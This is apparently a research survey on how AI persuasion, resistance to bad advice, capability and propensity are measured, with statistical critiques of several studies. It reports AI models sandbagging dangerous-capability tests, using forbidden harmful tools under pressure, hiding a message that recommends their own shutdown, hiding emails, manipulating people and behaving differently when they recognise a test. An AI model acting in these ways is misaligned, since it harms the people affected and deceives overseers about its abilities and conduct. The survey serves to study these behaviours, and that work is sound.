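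Vigilance may not be a single trait either. Under bad advice, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in code merging (60%) and the lowest in web navigation (0%). There were so few tasks that this could be partly due to chance, but it gives little reason to expect one vigilance score to predict another.

The models could often recognize bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that the malicious adviser wanted at −0.47 on average and those that the helpful adviser wanted at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust advisers too readily, which would make the failure more a matter of propensity than of capability.

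### Are strong persuaders easy to persuade?

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) measured both how well models persuade and how easily they are persuaded. It reported a "persuader–persuadable duality", meaning that models good at persuading others were easy to persuade. Nine open models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters played characters such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher. One model wrote an argument about a statement from a collection of tweets on the war in Ukraine, and another answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. The persuasion score was how much its answers changed.

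| Model | Rank at persuading | Rank at resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

The correlation between the models' ranks in persuading and resisting is only −0.22, although Roy calls the relation strongly negative. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5, and even that range depends on treating four Qwen models and two Llama relatives as unrelated. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini fit the claimed pattern well, but Llama-3.1-8B was near the top in both roles.

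The score also ignores the direction of the change. Persuaders could argue for or against the statement, and a listener who moved away from the persuader's position still counted as persuaded. A model whose answers change whenever the prompt gets longer would also look easy to persuade. Giving listeners a neutral text of the same length would show how much of the change came from the arguments.

### How round robins tie the scores together

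In a round robin, every model tries to persuade every other, so the same set of conversations provides both the persuading and the resisting scores. This can create a correlation between the two even if the abilities are unrelated. Suppose three models are equally persuasive, but A changes its belief by 5 points whoever is speaking, B by 10 and C by 30:

| Persuader | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Average as persuader |
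|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 5 | – | 30 | 17.5 |
| C | 5 | 10 | – | 7.5 |

C looks like the worst persuader only because it never has to persuade itself, the easiest listener. The correlation between persuading scores and susceptibility is exactly −1, so the best persuaders look like the hardest to persuade.

Roy included pairs in which a model tried to persuade a copy of itself. In the example, this would give all three persuaders the same average, 15. But a model's score against itself counts toward both its persuading average and its susceptibility. If models found their own style especially convincing, strong persuaders would look easy to persuade, which is what Roy reports. This probably explains little of the result, because the shared score is only a ninth of each average, and Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini were about as easy for other models to persuade.

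Debates with a single winner create a more direct link, since one model's success in persuading is the other's failure to persuade.

The social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny and colleagues developed for studying groups of people, separates the two roles. It treats the result when model i tries to persuade model j as a sum:

score = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ

Here m is the overall average, aᵢ is how persuasive i is in general, bⱼ is how easy j is to persuade in general, and gᵢⱼ is whatever is particular to that pair, including noise. For n models that don't face themselves, the estimate of persuasiveness is

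aᵢ = [(n − 1)² × Pᵢ + (n − 1) × Lᵢ] / [n × (n − 2)] − M × (n − 1) / (n − 2)

where Pᵢ is the model's average as persuader, Lᵢ is its average as listener and M is the average of all the scores. For C, this gives (4 × 7.5 + 2 × 30)/3 − 15 × 2 = 0. The result for A and B is also zero, so the estimates correctly show that the three are equally persuasive. Swapping P and L gives the estimate of b.

The correlation between a and b then measures whether persuasive models also tend to be easy to persuade. Researchers still have to correct it for noise, and the sample size is still the number of models. In Roy's data, the most easily persuaded listener changed about six times as much as the most resistant one, while the best persuader was only about 26% more effective than the worst. Because persuasiveness varied much less than susceptibility, noise could more easily hide or distort its relation to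 other traits.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by giving every model the same partner. Robinson and colleagues used one adviser for all models, and Dementaviciute and colleagues used one listener. Three of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted had originally used each model as its own listener, so a high score on the original versions could mean that a model was good at persuading or bad at resisting. However, results with a fixed partner may depend on which one researchers choose.

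### Nine tests of persuasion

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played the listener and GPT-4o the judge wherever a test needed one. One test, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate, gave unreliable results, partly because of a limit on message length. The main analyses use the other eight. The first five in this table involve rational persuasion and the last three manipulation:

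| Test | The model's task | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with the other tests' average ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise support for a debatable claim | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 | 0.54 |
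| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| MakeMePay | Con someone into donating money | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False Claim | Convince someone of a falsehood | −0.57 | −0.37 |

The rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 that reflects the choice of models. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

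Noise explains little of the disagreement. The eight tests had reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99, and correcting for noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29, even using the lower end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction larger. Repeating two of the tests with a different listener produced rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83.

Changing the character the listener played could matter much more. Reduce Meat used one character who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade, and the model rankings for the two characters had a correlation of −0.30.

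The ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers include all the weakest ones, and the tests' results for them were somewhat correlated (0.35 on average). The five models that they accessed through providers include the strongest, and for these the average correlation was 0.00. We would expect a low correlation anyway with only five models, most of them close in ability. But regulators care most about the strongest models, and how those models rank may depend largely on which test a developer picks.

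### Refusals and general ability

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The main analysis scored refused attempts as zero. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused every game of MakeMeSay.

Models also refused indirectly. In False Claim, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. With both kinds counted, refusal rates ranged from 12% to 84% across models, and models that refused more scored lower (correlation −0.81).

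When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The 91% could be too high if the model agreed to argue mainly for claims that were easier to defend. Even so, a low score on this test is poor evidence that a model can't mislead people. Developers can measure ability better by testing models before their final safety training.

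General ability accounts for some of the agreement that remains. The researchers measured it with one test of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. Controlling for it lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15, and the effect on individual pairs was often much larger:

| Pair of tests | Correlation | After controlling for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat | 0.56 | −0.01 |
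| False Claim and Reduce Meat | −0.11 | 0.39 |

The first pair seemed to agree about persuasion, but perhaps only because stronger models did better on both. The second pair seemed to disagree because stronger models more often declined to support falsehoods.

The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three manipulation tests had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational ones. This suggests that persuasion may consist of several abilities, or that models differ in which kinds of manipulation they refuse. The pattern is tentative, because none of the 18 groupings of the eight tests was statistically significant after correcting for the number of groupings tried.

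### Comparing persuasion with resistance

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement was that tests of the same trait should agree. Tests of persuasion barely meet this requirement, so a low correlation between one test of persuasion and one test of resistance to it is very weak evidence that the two abilities differ.

Suppose persuading and resisting persuasion were a single ability, and tests of resistance agreed with tests of persuasion as well as tests of persuasion agree with one another. The expected correlation between a persuasion test and a resistance test would then be only about 0.25. With fifteen models, an observed correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.68. A study would need about 124 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero. The result could also depend on which persuasion test is used, since MakeMePay and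 Subjective Opinion rank the models very differently.

Averaging several tests would help more than perfecting one. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.25, the average of eight persuasion tests and the average of eight resistance tests would have a correlation of

8 × 0.25 / (1 + 7 × 0.25) = 0.73

If the true correlation between the two averages were 0.3, a study of about 20 unrelated models would have an 80% chance of ruling out 0.73. But the prediction of 0.73 is uncertain, because the 0.25 it is based on could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Researchers would therefore need to measure how well the tests of each ability agree in the same models, scoring refusals separately and including both good and bad advice in the tests of resistance.

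## Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A locksmith, for example, can open the neighbors' doors but normally doesn't. The two concepts differ by definition, so no experiment is needed to tell them apart. Offense and defense, by contrast, might turn out to be the same ability, and so might persuasion and vigilance.

Experiments can also test whether a particular score measures capability, propensity or a mixture, and whether capability and propensity vary separately across models. Whether they vary separately matters for laws that identify dangerous models by their capabilities, but researchers can't show that they do with scores that mix the two.

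### Why a model might score low

If a model solves 20% of the tasks on a test of writing exploits, it may be unable to do better or unwilling to. The testers may also have given it a poor prompt, too few tools or too small a budget. Further observations can help tell these explanations apart:

| Observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score rises with clearer instructions, better tools or more time | The testers did not prompt the model well |
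| The model declines to answer | It will not |
| The score drops when testers describe the same questions as dangerous | It will not |
| The score is far below chance on multiple-choice questions | It will not |
| The score stays low whatever the testers try | It probably cannot |

Refusals are usually easy to see, but sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) is harder to detect because the wrong answers can look like honest mistakes. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which leading models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Someone who saw only the scores might report a single dissociation, even though the models had lost no ability.

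*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that separates propensity from capability. The researchers tell a model that developers will modify it if it does well on dangerous-capability tests, and that it should secretly underperform on them. They then give it harmless questions, either alone or with a note that presents them as part of such a test. The model and the questions are the same in both conditions, so lack of ability can't explain a lower score with the note. An unrelated note of the same length would show whether the extra text was merely distracting.

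Another test comes from psychologists, who use it to check whether patients are faking an impairment. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A model that gets only 5 right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't know the answers.

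Researchers can also try to recover a hidden ability by prompting the model, training it or changing its internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists studies that test such methods on "password-locked" models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These tests show whether a method can recover an ability known to exist. The same method may still miss an ability that a model hides in another way, so saying that a model "cannot" do a task means only that nobody has yet found a way to make it succeed.

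### Too little or too much

In the usual models of capability, more ability never lowers the chance of success, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a very cautious model might take the $10, and a reckless one might try for the $500.

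They give each question an interval of propensities that lead to success. The probability of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the interval, r is half its width, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first factor is small if the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small if it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the interval. The slope, a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1, is larger for narrower intervals, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at the limits.

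For the question about money, the interval for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1, so r is 2. If a is 1, a′ is 1.65.

- A model at −1, the middle of the interval, always succeeds.
- For a model at 1, the two factors are 0.999 and 0.5, and σ(a′r)² is 0.93, so it succeeds 54% of the time.
- A model at 2 is too cautious and succeeds 17% of the time. So does a model at −4, which is too reckless.

Without special instructions, GPT-4o had an estimated risk aversion of −1.34, Llama 3.2 of −2.79 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B of 1.10. With a equal to 1, the formula gives them success rates of 99%, 63% and 49% on this question. Llama 3.2 does much worse than GPT-4o because its risk aversion is too low for the question, and the DeepSeek model does much worse because its risk aversion is too high.

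If a model can't have too much of a trait, u is infinite. The second factor and the denominator are then 1, a′ equals a, and the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − l)))

This is the ordinary capability curve, and with a equal to 1 it is the equation that Desai and colleagues used.

The two-sided curve has an awkward consequence for tests of distinctness. Suppose success on task A requires a propensity between −3 and 1, and success on task B requires one between −1 and 3:

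| Model's propensity | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 54% | 4% |
| −1 | 100% | 54% |
| 1 | 54% | 100% |

Both scores rise from the first model to the second. From the second to the third, A falls and B rises. This is a reversed association, although the models differ in only one trait. As in Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, one score changes direction. When scores depend on a propensity, then, a reversed association or a crossed pair is not enough to conclude that two traits are involved.

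### Testing the model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in 12 models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. They wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each, so that mistakes would reflect propensities and not a lack of ability. They also told the models to show each propensity at levels from −3 to +3.

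The measured propensity usually followed the instructions. Its correlation with them was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only 4 of the 12 for introversion. This is good evidence that the method detects changes in behavior, but when a model's behavior doesn't change, the method can't show why. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side even when told to give opinions beyond its knowledge, and the researchers suggest that it either couldn't follow the instruction or resisted it.

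They then tried to predict which questions models would get right on a different test, where the accompanying text didn't answer half the questions. Predictions based on ratings of 18 abilities the questions required had an average accuracy of 0.670 to 0.686 (guessing would give 0.5). Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised this to 0.689 to 0.703. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity ratings improved predictions for a benchmark left out of training by 0.019 (p = 0.007), but made almost no difference when all six were in the training data.

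The gains are small, and the p-value assumes that the 12 models are independent, although they come from four families. The ratings also describe the questions, so a gain shows that propensities help explain which questions a model fails, not that equally capable models have different propensities.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, from October 2026, extends the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and conformity. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each aimed at one of six intervals, and GPT-5.1 then estimated each question's interval without seeing the intended one. The estimated and intended intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Picking one of the six intervals at random would give about 17% and 44%.

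This agreement shows that the questions fit their written definitions fairly well. The study did not estimate any AI system's propensities. It also rated each question only for the propensity that question was meant to measure, so it can't show whether questions about the need for power also measure how much a model values power, a separate propensity in the battery. Checking this would require the kind of comparison that Campbell and Fiske proposed.

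### Scoring only what a model attempts

Researchers often remove propensity from a capability score by leaving out refusals, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did for false claims. But the remaining questions may be easier than the ones the model refused.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. A model would solve 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones if it tried them all, for a score of 70%. If it refuses 40 of the hard questions, it gets 50 right out of the 60 it attempts. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 50%, and leaving them out gives 83%. A second model that attempts everything and scores 72% would look better by the first method and worse by the second.

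Researchers can make several improvements:

- They can report the full range of possible scores. If the model would have failed every refused question, its score is 50%. If it would have solved them all, it is 90%.
- They can give easy and hard questions their original weights. The model solved 5 of the 10 hard questions it attempted, which leads to the correct estimate of 70%. But ten questions are compatible with a success rate on hard questions of anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so the total could be between 57% and 83%.
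- They can compare two models only on questions that both attempted. This is a fair comparison, but it applies only to those questions.

Weighting by difficulty also assumes that the hard questions the model attempted are like the ones it refused. That assumption could fail if models tend to refuse questions they can't answer. A weak model that refused all such questions would then look as good as a strong one.

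### Measuring attempts alone

Researchers can measure a propensity by counting attempts, whether or not they succeed. For example, a test from the research organization FAR.AI counts how often models agree to persuade someone of a given claim. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) used it on three leading models from late 2025 in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. On clearly harmful topics, such as violence and human trafficking, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made an attempt less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

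Any of these models can write a persuasive paragraph, so the gap is a difference in propensity. Google's newer model attempted persuasion more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did so 35% of the time on the same topics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models attempted it less often than their predecessors. These differences are so large that a few models are enough to show that greater capability doesn't determine this propensity.

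The results also depend on the settings. Gemini 3 Pro made an attempt about 90% of the time with low reasoning and about 25% of the time with high reasoning. Removing two sentences from the prompt, one an instruction to persuade "as if your life depends on it", lowered the rate to 75%. A propensity score, like a capability score, therefore applies only under stated conditions.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives models simulated tools to remove the need for ability. Each model has a task, a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful tool that would achieve the same result. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names, although their descriptions and the warnings stayed the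 same. Some of that rise could come from an inability to recognize the danger.

A model that attempts manipulation more often isn't necessarily better at it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The model's success rate in changing participants' beliefs about policy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

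Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success. The lack of a significant difference only weakly supports this conclusion. The second version also included instructions not to deceive, so the conditions differed in more than the number of cues.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro has a similar problem. Google found that the model made more attempts at manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing some beliefs had more than doubled. They think the newer model is probably more effective too, but the estimates have very wide error bars, so this conclusion is also uncertain.

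### Is there a general propensity to manipulate?

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six settings: bargaining, debating, sharing a common pool of tokens, selling a product, rating candidates on a committee and sorting a manager's email. In each setting, they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the prompt allowed it. The rank correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of the first five settings. They conclude that models don't seem to have a stable propensity to manipulate.

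Six models are too few to rule out a general propensity. If every pair of settings had the same true correlation, its 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.59. The data are compatible with no general propensity, but also with a correlation of 0.5, which is high enough for an average over the five settings to measure one quite reliably. With 30 unrelated models, the same average correlation would give an interval from about −0.05 to 0.22, which would be good evidence against a strong general propensity.

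The settings also measure different things. In the debate, every model had to argue for a false claim and was scored on how often it shifted the jurors' beliefs, which requires skill. Two of the most negative correlations involve the debate (−0.54 with selling and −0.60 with sharing). The other eight correlations average 0.21, although leaving out such low values would raise any average.

Noise could also have lowered the correlations, since each model's rank in the token-sharing game comes from only 18 games. For comparison, researchers can measure how much rankings change when they only reword the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) did this for one model's rankings of 15 countries. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.985 after rewording and at 0.924 after a change in the context in which the model worked, so context had an effect beyond wording. Zaman and colleagues report that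 their rankings held under rewording in bargaining and selling, but they did not run this check in the other settings.

The study is stronger evidence that behavior depends on instructions. Grok 4 never exploited the common pool when the prompt forbade manipulation, but exploited it almost completely when the prompt allowed manipulation. In the email setting, Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost nothing under any instructions, while four of the other models often hid messages when they had permission.

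### When behavior depends on ability

Even when researchers measure propensity separately, it can rise or fall with capability because some behavior requires skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models to lower their MMLU accuracy to a chosen level. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform in this way. To score 50% on purpose, a model has to be able to answer more than half of the questions correctly and keep track of its mistakes. Weaker models may have had the same propensity but lacked the skill.

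A lack of ability can also look like a bad disposition. In one version of Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game, the penalty for lying was so large that lying was never worthwhile. The five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't, lied about as often as before. The researchers attribute this to Llama's failure to work out the effect of the penalty. Llama lied less often overall than any of the other five, so a stronger disposition to lie would not explain the result well.

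Studies disagree on how propensity relates to general ability. Sehwag and colleagues report that the two are largely unrelated. *CogManip* (2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies and found that models with high general scores mostly manipulated more, with GPT-5.4 as the exception. A total over 15 strategies may partly measure skill, since a model can use only the strategies it has mastered. Differences in training could also explain this pattern, as they could the correlations that Ren and colleagues calculate for safety benchmarks.

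Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Propensity Inference* by measuring how a model's behavior changes with its situation. They tested 23 models in 11 settings where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. Comparing a model with itself holds its capability constant. Some changes gave the model a goal or made its goals conflict with people's. Of the clear effects these changes had, 92% were increases in behavior against people's wishes. This consistency suggests a general tendency, although the overall rates of such behavior varied widely between models and settings.

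The researchers still advise caution about comparing models, partly because some models recognize that they are being tested. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, those in the Claude 4.5 family mentioned this most often. Adding a goal conflict raised the odds of such remarks by up to about a factor of two, so a change meant to tempt the model also made the test easier to recognize.

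Recognizing a test is itself a capability. If stronger models recognize more tests and behave better when they do, they will look safer than weaker ones, even if all of them behave the same way in ordinary use. Researchers can compare responses in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.
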